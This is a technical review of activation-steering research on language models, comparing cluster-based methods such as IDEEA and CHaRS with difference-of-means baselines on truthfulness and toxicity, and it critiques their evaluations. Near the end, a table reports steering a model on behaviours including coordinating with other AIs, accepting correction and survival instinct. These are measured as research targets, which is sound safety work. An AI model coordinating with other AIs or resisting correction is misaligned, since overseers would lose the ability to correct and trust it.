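A probe may rely on information that the later layers don't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into SAE features and switched off different sets of them. Switching off features selected partly for their activity changed the model's answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features that best matched the probe's weights. The weights alone therefore didn't identify the features that mattered most to the model's behaviour.

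An effective steering direction may not resemble the output it produces, because later layers transform it. Nadaf's vectors tended to work best in early layers, but answers usually became readable with the lens only in much later layers. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly unrelated fragments, even for tasks on which steering was over 90% accurate. This fits the idea that the vectors specify a task, such as making a word plural, and that later layers compute the answer.

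A strong steering effect also doesn't prove that a direction matches the model's own representation of a property. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) distinguishes between changing the output and changing it by the right amount. Suppose a model adds two numbers, and a researcher tries to raise its internal value for one of them by 3. If the answer rises by 10 instead of 3, the direction affects the output, but the intervention hasn't simply added 3 to that number.

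## Trials of steering by matched clusters in attention heads

A difference-of-means vector may fit poorly when a concept takes several forms. Toxic comments, for example, include insults, threats and obscenity. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, points out that a single vector moves all of these in the same way, even if they lie in different regions of activation space. A single vector can also mix concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, matched each activation from unsafe responses with a similar one from safe responses and trained a small SAE on the differences. They found that the "unsafe" steering vector contained components related to refusing, and that removing these changed the model's behaviour.

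Wang and colleagues introduced IDEEA in September 2026. The method works inside individual attention heads, where it clusters the activations of each class and selects one of several steering vectors for each input. It builds on an earlier method that used one vector per head.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA 7B to separate true answers from false ones. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data, while many were near chance. Their method, ITI, steers only the K most accurate heads. In each of these, it replaces the output a with

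a + ασv

where v points from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v, and α sets the strength. The method repeats this for every generated token.

On TruthfulQA, ITI raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 42.3%. Steering along random directions gave 31.2% and steering along the probes' own weights gave 34.8%, so the difference of means again steered better than the probe. Steering every head gave only 35.4%, which supports using probes to choose where to steer.

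### Why refusals raise the truth rate

*TruthfulQA* (2021) counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness.

Suppose a model gives 50 true answers, 10 false ones and 40 refusals. If refusals count as true but uninformative, its truth rate is 90%, and 60% of its answers are informative. If steering turns all 10 false answers and 20 of the true ones into refusals, the truth rate rises to 100%, but the share of answers that are both true and informative falls from 50% to 30%.

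Truth vectors may even encourage refusals. "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some of the questions, so the average "true" activation may partly represent refusing. Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as they increased the steering strength. In Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, ITI raised the truth rate from 55.6% to 88.6% but the combined score only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

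Li and colleagues compute their score by multiplying the truth rate by the information rate. The IDEEA study uses the same name for its score but seems to count the answers that are both true and informative. For unsteered Gemma 2 2B, the two rates are 0.886 and 0.392, which multiply to 0.347, but the reported score is 0.279. Counting individual answers gives a lower score when many of the true answers are refusals.

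### How IDEEA chooses a direction

IDEEA has four steps:

1. Rank the attention heads by probe accuracy and keep the top K, as in ITI.
2. In each of these heads, run k-means separately on the activations of true and false answers, with the same number of clusters for both.
3. Pair each false cluster with one true cluster.
4. During generation, use the head's current activation to choose one of the paired directions, and add it with strength ασ.

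For the pairing, let vᵢ be the direction from the i-th false centroid to the true centroid paired with it. The method chooses the one-to-one pairing that maximises

Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

over all pairs of directions i < j. Wang and colleagues reason that these directions should agree because all the clusters concern the same concept. They used between two and six clusters per class. Six clusters allow 720 pairings, few enough to try them all.

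Imagine a head whose activations have two entries, with these centroids:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | (1, 1) | (5, 1) |
| True answers | (2, 3) | (5, 4) |

Pairing clusters that have the same number gives the directions (1, 2) and (0, 3), whose cosine is 0.89. The other pairing gives (4, 3) and (−3, 2), with a cosine of −0.33, so the method uses the first pairing.

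The nearest-cluster rule is one of two rules for choosing a direction. It finds the true or false centroid closest to the current activation and uses the direction of the pair that centroid belongs to. For an activation a = (4, 1), the closest centroid is (5, 1), so the direction is (0, 3).

The min-perp rule chooses the direction with the shortest component perpendicular to the activation:

‖v − (v·a / ‖a‖²) a‖

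This length is 1.70 for (1, 2) and 2.91 for (0, 3), so min-perp chooses (1, 2). The aim is to add the target concept while preserving as much as possible of what the activation already represents. But the formula as written doesn't distinguish directions that point along the activation from those that point against it, and adding one that points against it would partly cancel the activation.

If the clusters in each class are equally large, the difference of means in this example is (0.5, 2.5). Adding this vector moves both false centroids to within 0.71 of their paired true centroids, so a single vector already works fairly well. Several vectors help most when different regions need very different shifts, but the pairing objective favours similar shifts.

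### Results on TruthfulQA

Wang and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used half of the questions to train probes and fit clusters, and the other half for evaluation. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, they chose the settings on four fifths of the evaluation questions and scored the method on the rest. They used two fine-tuned Llama 2 7B models to judge whether the answers were true and informative.

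Spectral editing of activations (SEA) was the strongest baseline on average. It projects activations onto directions associated with the positive examples and removes directions associated with the negative ones. The table shows the combined scores for the baselines and min-perp.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
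| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

The average gain over the unsteered model was 34.2% for min-perp and 28.5% for nearest-cluster, compared with 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI. One of the two IDEEA variants scored best on four models, and SEA scored best on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

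Min-perp's average advantage over SEA comes from one model, Gemma 2 2B. Min-perp doubled that model's very low starting score, while SEA slightly reduced it. On the other five models, the average gain was about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Min-perp still outperformed ITI on those five, where ITI gained only about 6%.

Counting wins for the better of two variants also favours IDEEA, because a user would need labelled test questions to know which variant to choose. Min-perp alone beat every baseline on only two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

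The researchers attribute ITI's low score on Llama 2 7B to refusals, but their breakdown of the answers doesn't support this. Under ITI, refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of all answers, while uninformative answers rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. The increase came from uninformative answers that the researchers did not count as refusals, which rose from 0.5% to 14.5%. In Llama 3 8B, ITI almost eliminated refusals, but uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%. Steering may have produced other kinds of uninformative answers, or the count may have missed refusals with unusual wording.

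In Llama 2 7B, min-perp did reduce refusals, to 8.1%, and uninformative answers overall, to 15.2%. SEA reduced them further, to 7.6% and 10.9%, without choosing among clusters. Avoiding refusals therefore doesn't require a separate vector for each region.

### Economic games, political statements and toxicity

The remaining trials used only Llama 3 8B. In the economic game, the model chose between two ways to split a payoff with an anonymous partner. The researchers steered it towards competitiveness, dislike of inequality, self-interest or concern for total welfare. They used 1,200 choices per method and trait to estimate how strongly the model's choices reflected the intended trait.

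| Method | Average gain over unsteered | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| IDEEA, nearest-cluster | 292% | 0.55 |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 262% | 0.54 |
| ITI | 269% | 0.51 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 205% | 0.51 |
| Prompt naming the trait | 272% | 0.53 |
| Prompt stating the decision rule | 460% | 0.73 |

The percentages are large mainly because two of the traits had unsteered coefficients below 0.09. Nearest-cluster raised the coefficient for dislike of inequality from 0.085 to 0.561, a gain of 560%, but raised the one for self-interest only from 0.557 to 0.657, a gain of 18%. Averaging the coefficients instead of the percentage gains makes the differences between steering methods much smaller and puts min-perp ahead of ITI.

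The game also had no held-out test. The researchers chose the settings and reported the results on the same responses. This favours methods with more settings to try, and IDEEA had 45 combinations while ITI had 9. The prompt with the decision rule worked best, but the researchers treat it as an upper bound because it reveals what they are measuring.

In the political trial, the model received left-leaning statements, and a judge model counted how often the output was a right-leaning version. The success rate was 12% without steering, 50.6% with min-perp, 46.2% with nearest-cluster and 45.6% with contrastive activation addition. The reported uncertainties for the three steering methods are 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, so the trial doesn't clearly show that any one of the methods is better than the others.

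For toxicity, the researchers built the vectors from one dataset of safe and unsafe responses and tested them on malicious prompts from another. Nearest-cluster raised the share of safe responses from 0.740 to 0.847, compared with 0.791 for ITI and 0.789 for min-perp. A single SAE feature did better, at 0.917. The judge labeled incoherent responses separately, so the feature could not score well just by making the text incoherent. At least for this task, then, one fixed direction can work better than choosing among several. On the political statements, however, the SAE method's success rate was 0.2%.

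### Removing the pairing and measuring the clusters

To test whether the pairing matters, Wang and colleagues removed it. For each activation, this version finds the nearest true centroid and the nearest false centroid, then subtracts the false one from the true one. In the example above, the nearest true centroid to the activation (4, 1) is (2, 3), and the nearest false centroid is (5, 1). The resulting direction is (−3, 2), which points more sideways than upward.

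Another version used the silhouette score to set the number of clusters separately for each head and class. The table compares both versions with ITI, using the same cross-validation as before.

| Model | ITI | No pairing | No pairing, silhouette chooses the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.509 | 0.661 | 0.613 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.752 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.810 |
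| Llama 3 8B | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.403 |

The version without the pairing scored lower than nearest-cluster on all six models, by 0.033 on average. If the pairing made no difference, all six scores would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests because the models answered the same questions. The experiment also doesn't test the objective itself, since any one-to-one pairing might have helped. Random pairings would be a useful control.

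Selecting by silhouette lowered the scores on all six models again, by another 0.041 on average. This version did no better than ITI on five of the six, so clusters that scored well on a standard measure brought almost no benefit over a single vector.

One likely reason is that irrelevant groupings can have high silhouette scores, as the answer letters did in the toy data. True answers might form tight clusters by topic or phrasing, and these clusters may not need different steering vectors.

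However, the silhouette experiment changes three things at once. It chooses the number of clusters by a different criterion, and it lets that number differ between heads and between true and false answers. The standard version also has an advantage because the researchers tune its number of clusters on the TruthfulQA score. A cleaner test would use the silhouette to choose one number for all the heads and keep the pairing. The result is good evidence against using the silhouette to set up this method, but weaker evidence that cluster quality doesn't matter for steering.

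The best number of clusters varied a good deal when the researchers tuned the settings on all the evaluation questions. For Gemma 2 9B, it was six with the min-perp rule and two with the nearest-cluster rule. The two rules should roughly agree if the number mainly reflected how many regions truthfulness occupies. Across all models and both rules, two or three clusters were best in 8 of 12 cases, so there is little sign that finer clustering generally helps.

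### Does truthfulness occupy several regions?

Most of the direct evidence that true answers occupy several regions comes from plots. In a PCA plot of one head in Llama 2 7B, the true answers form more than one dense area. ITI moves the false answers onto part of the area the true answers cover, while two cluster-based vectors spread them over more of it. The same pattern appears in plots for other heads, models and projection methods.

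For the plots across models, the researchers selected the three heads in each model where clustering improved the overlap most, so these heads are not typical. Better overlap also follows partly from arithmetic, because adding the full difference between two paired centroids moves the false centroid exactly onto the true one, even if the clusters reflect only the topic of the question.

The IDEEA study leaves out two controls that would make the test stronger. The first would keep the same set of vectors but assign them to inputs at random. If the scores stayed the same, choosing vectors by region would not be responsible for the gains. The second would apply the best single vector from the set to every input.

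Because the method steers heads in many layers, its edits to early layers also change the activations that reach later ones. The clusters in those later layers come from an unsteered model, so the nearest centroid may no longer be the right one to steer by. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this drift and suggest using IDEEA in a single layer, but they didn't measure how large the drift is.

### Other methods that steer by cluster

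Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, developed an earlier method called ACT. For each question, they subtracted the average activation of the false answers from that of the true answers, then clustered these differences. This should cancel much of the effect of topic, which IDEEA's clusters can still contain. ACT trains a probe for each cluster and steers with all of them at once instead of choosing one. Each vector has a strength of

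α(1 − p + β)

where p is its probe's estimate that the activation is already truthful and β is a constant. Activations that look untruthful therefore get a larger push.

On LLaMA 7B, the combined TruthfulQA score was 23.1% without steering, 27.6% with one steering vector and 40.4% with several. Also adapting the steering strength raised the score to 42.3%. The full method changed the model's predictions on ordinary text about as much as the single vector did, so a larger overall disturbance probably doesn't explain the gain. The evidence for separate clusters is a t-SNE plot of six question categories, which has the usual weaknesses of such plots.

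Wang, Chen and colleagues also asked ten people to evaluate the answers. They rated 23.4% of the unsteered model's answers as true, close to the automatic judge's 24.0%. With ACT, they rated 47.9% as true, compared with 58.0% for the automatic judge. The improvement measured by the automatic judge was therefore nearly 10 percentage points too large. IDEEA's scores come from different automatic judges and were not checked by people, so they could contain a similar error.

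In *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, Kayan and Zhang (2025) used clusters to improve reasoning. They subtracted activations on ordinary prompts from activations on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, then ran k-means on the differences. For a new problem, their method projects the activation onto every centroid and adds the sum of the projections. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3 8B solved 68% of school mathematics problems without steering, 74% with a difference-of-means vector and 78% with this method.

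The centroids were only 8 to 22 degrees apart, so they all pointed in nearly the same direction. The method probably varied the strength of the steering more than its direction. A control that used the single vector with a strength adjusted to each input would show how much the clusters add.

The IDEEA study doesn't compare its method with either of these. As of early October 2026, no other team appears to have published a retest of IDEEA.

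## Clustered optimal-transport steering and its independent retest

IDEEA pairs each cluster of false answers with exactly one cluster of true answers and steers along one of the resulting directions. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHaRS, which pairs clusters using optimal transport and allows a cluster to have several partners. It moves each activation by a blend of directions. In October 2026, Makarov published an independent retest examining how much CHaRS adds to an ordinary difference of means.

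### The cheapest way to move points

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one set of points onto another while minimizing a total over all the moves, usually the sum of squared distances. Suppose points at 0 and 1 on a line must move to 2 and 5. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 5 gives a total of 2² + 4² = 20. Moving 0 to 5 and 1 to 2 gives 5² + 1² = 26, so the first plan is better.

In steering, the points to move are source activations, from text with the behaviour the researcher wants to remove. The destinations are target activations, from text without it. Finding the cheapest plan is hard for most distributions in thousands of dimensions, but there is a formula for two normal (Gaussian) distributions. On a line, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the cheapest plan moves each point x to

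T(x) = m₂ + (s₂/s₁)(x − m₁)

If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 6 and standard deviation 1, a point at 4 moves to 8 and a point at −4 moves to 4. The first moves 4 units and the second 8, because the distribution has to narrow as well as shift.

If the two standard deviations are equal, the formula becomes T(x) = x + (m₂ − m₁), which moves every point by the difference of means. In many dimensions, a matrix replaces s₂/s₁, and it has no effect when the two covariances are equal. Adding the difference of means at a strength of 1 therefore turns one Gaussian into another with the same covariance while moving the points as little as possible on average.

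This result explains when a single vector is enough to match two distributions. It doesn't guarantee good steering, which also depends on the later layers.

### CHaRS step by step

CHaRS treats each class as a mixture of several Gaussians instead of one. It has four steps:

1. Run k-means separately on the source and target activations. A cluster's size is its share of the activations in its class.
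2. Compute a soft pairing, a table of how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster.
3. For each source cluster, average the target centroids it goes to, weighted by the pairing, and subtract its own centroid. This gives the cluster's displacement.
4. During generation, move each activation by a mixture of the displacements, with more weight on clusters that are large and nearby.

Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the source and target centroids, pᵢ and qⱼ the cluster sizes, and πᵢⱼ the share that goes from source cluster i to target cluster j. Each source cluster must send out exactly pᵢ in total, and each target cluster must receive exactly qⱼ. Within these limits, the method minimises

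Σ πᵢⱼ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + ε Σ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ

The first term favours short moves, the second favours spreading each cluster over many partners, and ε sets the balance between them. When ε is small, each source cluster is matched to only a few target clusters. As ε grows, each is matched to more, until every source cluster is spread over all the target clusters in proportion to their sizes.

If dᵢ is the displacement of source cluster i, steering replaces an activation x with

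x + α Σ wᵢ(x) dᵢ, with wᵢ(x) proportional to pᵢ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/(σh))

where the weights add up to 1 and h is the median squared distance from x to the source centroids. This is the version in the released code; the paper scales the distances slightly differently. A small σ concentrates the weight on the nearest clusters, while a large one makes distance almost irrelevant.

Abdullaev and colleagues assume that paired clusters have the same covariance, so each cluster only needs to shift. They tried giving each cluster its own variances, but this didn't help, possibly because they had too little data to estimate them. With one cluster per class, CHaRS is the same as adding the difference of means.

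### Toxicity results and the missing baseline

To reduce toxic text, the team steered three models at every layer, fitting each layer's map after steering the earlier ones. The main baseline was Linear-AcT, an earlier method that shifts and rescales each entry of an activation separately. The models continued 1,000 prompts likely to produce toxic text. A trained classifier and Llama 3 8B each labeled the continuations, and the table shows the share each labeled toxic.

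| Model and judge | Unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, classifier | 2.93% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 | 10.77% | 4.60% | 3.63% |
| Llama 3 8B, classifier | 4.80% | 1.93% | 1.23% |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 | 14.60% | 7.73% | 4.80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, classifier | 3.43% | 1.80% | 1.03% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 | 10.27% | 6.10% | 4.97% |

CHaRS did better in every row. On Gemma, however, the classifier flagged about five continuations per 1,000 as toxic with CHaRS instead of seven, and the reported spreads overlap. The differences are clearer in the two larger models.

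CHaRS had slightly worse side effects than Linear-AcT in the paper's results, although the paper describes them as no worse. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose more with CHaRS in all three models. In Llama 3 8B, it was 9.17 without steering, 9.32 with Linear-AcT and 9.85 with CHaRS. Gemma's accuracy on exam questions fell from 53.0% to 51.8% with Linear-AcT and to 50.7% with CHaRS. Part of the lower toxicity with CHaRS may therefore come from a stronger intervention overall.

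The larger problem is that the toxicity experiments don't include the natural baseline for measuring what the clusters add, which is the same method with one cluster. This simpler method, called Mean-AcT, uses the difference of means at every layer. According to Makarov, the paper that introduced both AcT methods found almost no difference between them on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.54% toxic continuations for Mean-AcT and 0.56% for Linear-AcT.

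In separate experiments on refusal, CHaRS generally had a somewhat larger effect than a single vector.

The direct evidence for several regions is also limited. Abdullaev and colleagues show PCA and t-SNE plots coloured by k-means cluster, but k-means divides data into clusters even when the data is continuous. The plots use activations on harmful instructions, so they don't show whether toxic comments occupy several regions.

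### Why the displacements average to the difference of means

Makarov proved that the pairing can't change the average displacement. If each displacement counts in proportion to the size of its source cluster, then

Σ pᵢdᵢ = difference of means

for every possible pairing. This is a known property of such transport maps, which Makarov applies to steering.

Each dᵢ is an average of target centroids minus aᵢ, so the sum Σ pᵢdᵢ splits into a target part minus a source part. In the target part, each centroid bⱼ has weight qⱼ, the total its cluster receives under any pairing, so this part is the mean of all the target activations. The source part, Σ pᵢaᵢ, is the mean of all the source activations.

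Suppose the source centroids are (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the target centroids are (2, 0) and (5, 4). In both classes, the first cluster has size 0.75 and the second 0.25. The pairing with the lowest transport cost sends the first source cluster to the first target cluster and the second to the second. The table compares it with a fully blurred pairing and with the pairing that has the highest transport cost.

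| Pairing | Displacement of the large cluster | Displacement of the small cluster | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | (2, 0) | (1, 4) | (1.75, 1) |
| Fully blurred | (2.75, 1) | (−1.25, 1) | (1.75, 1) |
| Most expensive | (3, 1.33) | (−2, 0) | (1.75, 1) |

The source mean is (1, 0) and the target mean is (2.75, 1), so the difference of means is also (1.75, 1). The pairing only affects how this total is divided between the clusters.

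An individual activation can still move differently, because its weights depend on its position. With the optimal pairing and σ = 1, an activation very close to (4, 0) moves by almost exactly (1, 4). But an activation at (4, 10), directly above the same centroid, has squared distances of 116 and 100 to the two centroids. This multiplies the nearer cluster's relative weight by only e^0.16 ≈ 1.17, which changes the weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.72 and 0.28. The activation moves by (1.72, 1.12), nearly the difference of means. Reducing σ to 0.1 raises the factor to about 5 and changes the shift to (1.38, 2.49).

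The activation at (4, 10) behaves much like tokens do at the original settings. The CHaRS code for toxicity averages the activations over each comment, clusters these averages into four groups per class, and then steers individual tokens. The four centroids lie close together and far from most tokens. In the two models Makarov measured, proximity typically raised the closest cluster's weight relative to the farthest one's by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.29. The average shift differed from the difference of means by 0.7% to 2.7% of its length.

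### The retest at the original settings

Makarov retested CHaRS on two base models with about 2 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. Makarov computed the steering maps from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. The models then continued 3,000 fairly toxic prompts, and the toxic-bert classifier scored the continuations.

In the first test, which steered a single layer, CHaRS and the difference of means did not differ significantly at strengths of 1, 2 or 3. At a strength of 2, they produced identical text for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

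The second test was closer to the original experiment. Makarov ran the released CHaRS code at every layer and compared it with Mean-AcT. A lack of significant difference might only reflect too little data, so Makarov used equivalence tests, which count two methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within a chosen margin. Makarov set the margins, 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity, before the run but didn't register them publicly.

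| Model and strength | Difference in toxicity | Difference in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| Gemma, 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite, 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite, 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

The differences are relative to Mean-AcT, and all eight intervals are inside their margins. The original paper reported 21% less toxicity than with Linear-AcT on Gemma. An advantage that large over Mean-AcT would have been easy to detect.

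In the retest, Makarov always took the most likely next token, while the original study sampled, and the two studies used different classifiers. The retest also left out Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the models on which CHaRS had its largest reported advantages. Steering at every layer raised Gemma's perplexity on human-written text by 24% to 26%, compared with 1.5% to 7.2% in earlier papers, though those papers used Wikipedia text. Makarov fitted each method only once, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between fits.

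Makarov found an exception when he fitted the maps on the last token of each comment instead of the average. On Granite at a strength of 3, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than a difference of means fitted in the same way. On Gemma, the gap between the two methods was not significant. The equivalence may therefore not extend to uses of CHaRS that rely on last-token activations, including the refusal experiments.

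### A variant with 32 token clusters

If CHaRS matches the difference of means because its weights barely vary, a version with more selective weights might do better. Makarov built one by fitting the clusters on individual tokens, up to 16 per comment, and changing three other settings. The table also includes a nearly constant variant, which uses the same clusters and pairing but shifts every token by almost the same amount.

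| Setting | Original | Token-level variant | Nearly constant variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on | average of each comment | single tokens | single tokens |
| Clusters per class | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Pairing | blurred | sharp | sharp |
| σ | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Weights include cluster size | yes | yes | no |

Without steering, about 465 of the 3,000 continuations on Gemma were more likely toxic than not. Steering at a strength of 3 reduced this number to 50 with the difference of means and 26 with the token-level variant. On Granite, the number fell from about 615 to 128 with the difference of means and 30 with the token-level variant.

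The average toxicity score was 37% to 39% lower with the variant than with the difference of means on Gemma, and 51% to 61% lower on Granite, depending on the random seed for k-means. The difference of means had already removed most of the toxicity, so the improvement is smaller as a share of the unsteered score. The difference of means reduced that score by 85% on Gemma and 76% on Granite, and the variant reduced it by 91% on both.

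The advantage depended on strong steering. At a strength of 1, there was no significant difference on either model. The advantage also depended on the layer. It almost vanished at a strength of 3 when Makarov steered Gemma a quarter of the way through its layers. Makarov chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts, which may have made the variant look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

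More selective weights weren't enough without a sharp pairing. With the blurred pairing from the CHaRS code, the token-level variant produced repeated fragments at a strength of 3. A possible reason appears in the worked example, where the blurred pairing gives the small cluster a displacement of (−1.25, 1), which points partly backwards compared with the difference of means. Weights that barely vary cancel this out, but selective weights apply it to tokens near that cluster. On the real models, the blurred pairing produced much larger sideways shifts, though Makarov didn't test whether they caused the repetition.

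The broken text also received low toxicity scores, so a low score alone isn't enough evidence that steering worked. The variant with the sharp pairing passed a check for broken text, since its output was about as repetitive as the output from difference-of-means steering.

### Fluency and disagreement between classifiers

Strong steering made the text less fluent with both methods. At a strength of 3, the difference of means raised median perplexity by 33% on Gemma and 36% on Granite. The token-level variant was somewhat worse at the same strength, mostly on Granite, where its perplexity was another 17% higher.

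Comparing the methods at equal strength may be unfair, because a method could remove more toxicity just by steering harder. Makarov therefore also compared them at equal toxicity. The difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the variant's toxicity at strength 3. At equal toxicity, the variant was more fluent, with perplexity 7.2% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite.

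Steering should also preserve the quality of a model's writing on non-toxic prompts. At a strength of 3, the variant raised perplexity on these prompts by 25% on Gemma and 37% on Granite, compared with 23% and 28% for the difference of means.

The size of the advantage also depended on the classifier. Toxic-bert was trained on the same collection of comments Makarov used to build the steering maps, so the maps might remove exactly the features it detects. Two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and the other on the ToxiGen dataset, provide a check. The table shows how much less toxicity the variant left than the difference of means did at a strength of 3.

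| Classifier | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-bert | 39% | 61% |
| Offensive tweets | 9% | 18% |
| ToxiGen | 21% (not significant) | 56% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a classifier that gives harmless text a moderate score leaves less room for a relative reduction. All three favour the variant on Granite. The evidence is weaker on Gemma, especially because the variant had no significant advantage on the tweet classifier at a strength of 2.

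ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate, which may explain the weaker result there. The clusters with the longest displacements contained mostly profanity, slurs and degenerate strings, so the variant may be better at removing offensive words than hostile ideas. Makarov didn't ask people to rate the text.

The fluency comparison also depends on which classifier is used to match texts for toxicity. With any of three other classifiers in place of toxic-bert, the variant's perplexity was only 3% to 7% lower than that of the difference of means.

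### Steering quantized models

Developers often quantize a model before using it, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes the activations, so clusters and displacements fitted on the original model may no longer be accurate. Makarov tested an 8-bit format, INT8, and a 4-bit format, NF4. For each format, the table compares the token-level variant with the difference of means at a strength of 3, as scored by toxic-bert.

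| Model format | Less toxicity on Gemma | Less toxicity on Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 39% | 61% |
| INT8, original map | 29% | 60% |
| NF4, original map | 46% | 56% |
| NF4, map fitted again | 36% | 57% |

The variant kept its advantage in every case and removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity. Using the original map on the NF4 models didn't leave significantly more toxicity than fitting a new one. The confidence intervals include some extra toxicity, but at most 14% of the amount that the difference of means leaves. A developer could therefore probably fit the map once and reuse it, although Makarov tested only two small models.

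The averaging identity helps explain why clustering doesn't make the steering more fragile. As long as the average weights stay close to the cluster sizes, the average shift has to follow the difference of means, even if quantization changes the individual clusters. With σ = 1 and the blurred pairing, NF4 moved the average shift by 11% to 13% of its length, about as much as it moved the difference of means itself. When the weights ignored cluster size, the average shift was no longer tied to the difference of means, and changing the random seed for k-means alone moved it by 12% to 29%.

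Before any steering, NF4 raised Granite's toxicity by 12%. Gemma's rose by 8%, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Why the cause remains open

The nearly constant variant gives every token almost the same shift, yet at strengths of 2 and 3 it left 14% to 30% less toxicity than the difference of means. This casts doubt on the explanation that the token-level variant succeeds because different tokens need different shifts.

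A constant shift can do this because the nearly constant variant ignores cluster size, so the averaging identity doesn't apply to it. In the worked example, the plain average of (2, 0) and (1, 4) is (1.5, 2), which is longer than the difference of means, (1.75, 1), and points in a different direction. In the real models, the nearly constant variant's shift was 4% to 10% larger along the difference of means and had a small perpendicular component. Some of its advantage could therefore come from stronger steering or from a better single direction.

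On Granite, the token-level variant did clearly better than the nearly constant one at strengths of 2 and 3, so selective weights may matter there. On Gemma, toxicity didn't differ significantly between the two variants at those strengths. The Granite result doesn't establish that selective weights matter, because the variants differ both in σ and in whether they use cluster size. A cleaner control would steer every token by the token-level variant's average shift. Makarov didn't run this control or test whether a simpler pairing, such as sending each cluster to its nearest target, would work as well as optimal transport.

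The study also didn't check whether toxic activations form distinct regions. Most of the largest clusters contained function words and other common words, which suggests that the clustering sorted tokens largely by their role in a sentence rather than by type of toxicity.

The variant moved words typical of toxic comments only 1% to 6% more along the difference of means than the ordinary method did, so it didn't work by pushing toxic words much harder either. It moved function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less in that direction. It also gave each token its own sideways shift, typically 30% to 40% as long as the difference of means. Any of these changes could have lowered toxicity, and Makarov didn't remove them one at a time to see which did.

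### Other behaviours and the authors' response

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares a lead author with CHaRS, compares CHaRS with a fixed vector on other behaviours. The experiments steered Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice questions while a system prompt discouraged the behaviour. The paper's new method pulls each activation towards nearby target examples and pushes it away from nearby source examples, without using clusters. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour.

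| Behaviour | Unsteered | Difference of means | CHaRS | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| Accepting correction | 0.05% | 33.8% | 38.8% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 1.3% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 58.5% |

CHaRS did better than the difference of means on two behaviours and worse on two others, and it had almost no effect on hallucination. Every method had a negligible effect on two further behaviours, survival instinct and sycophancy. Different starting points for k-means barely changed the CHaRS results. But each behaviour had only 50 test questions, and the team chose the layer and steering strength using another 50, so a poor choice of settings could explain some of the differences.

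The new method had the highest probability on all four behaviours in the table, though its lead on coordination was under 1 percentage point. Steering that adapts to each activation may therefore help even without clusters.

The retest cites this paper, so this paper isn't a response to the retest. As of early October 2026, just after the retest came out, CHaRS doesn't appear to have replied to it publicly.
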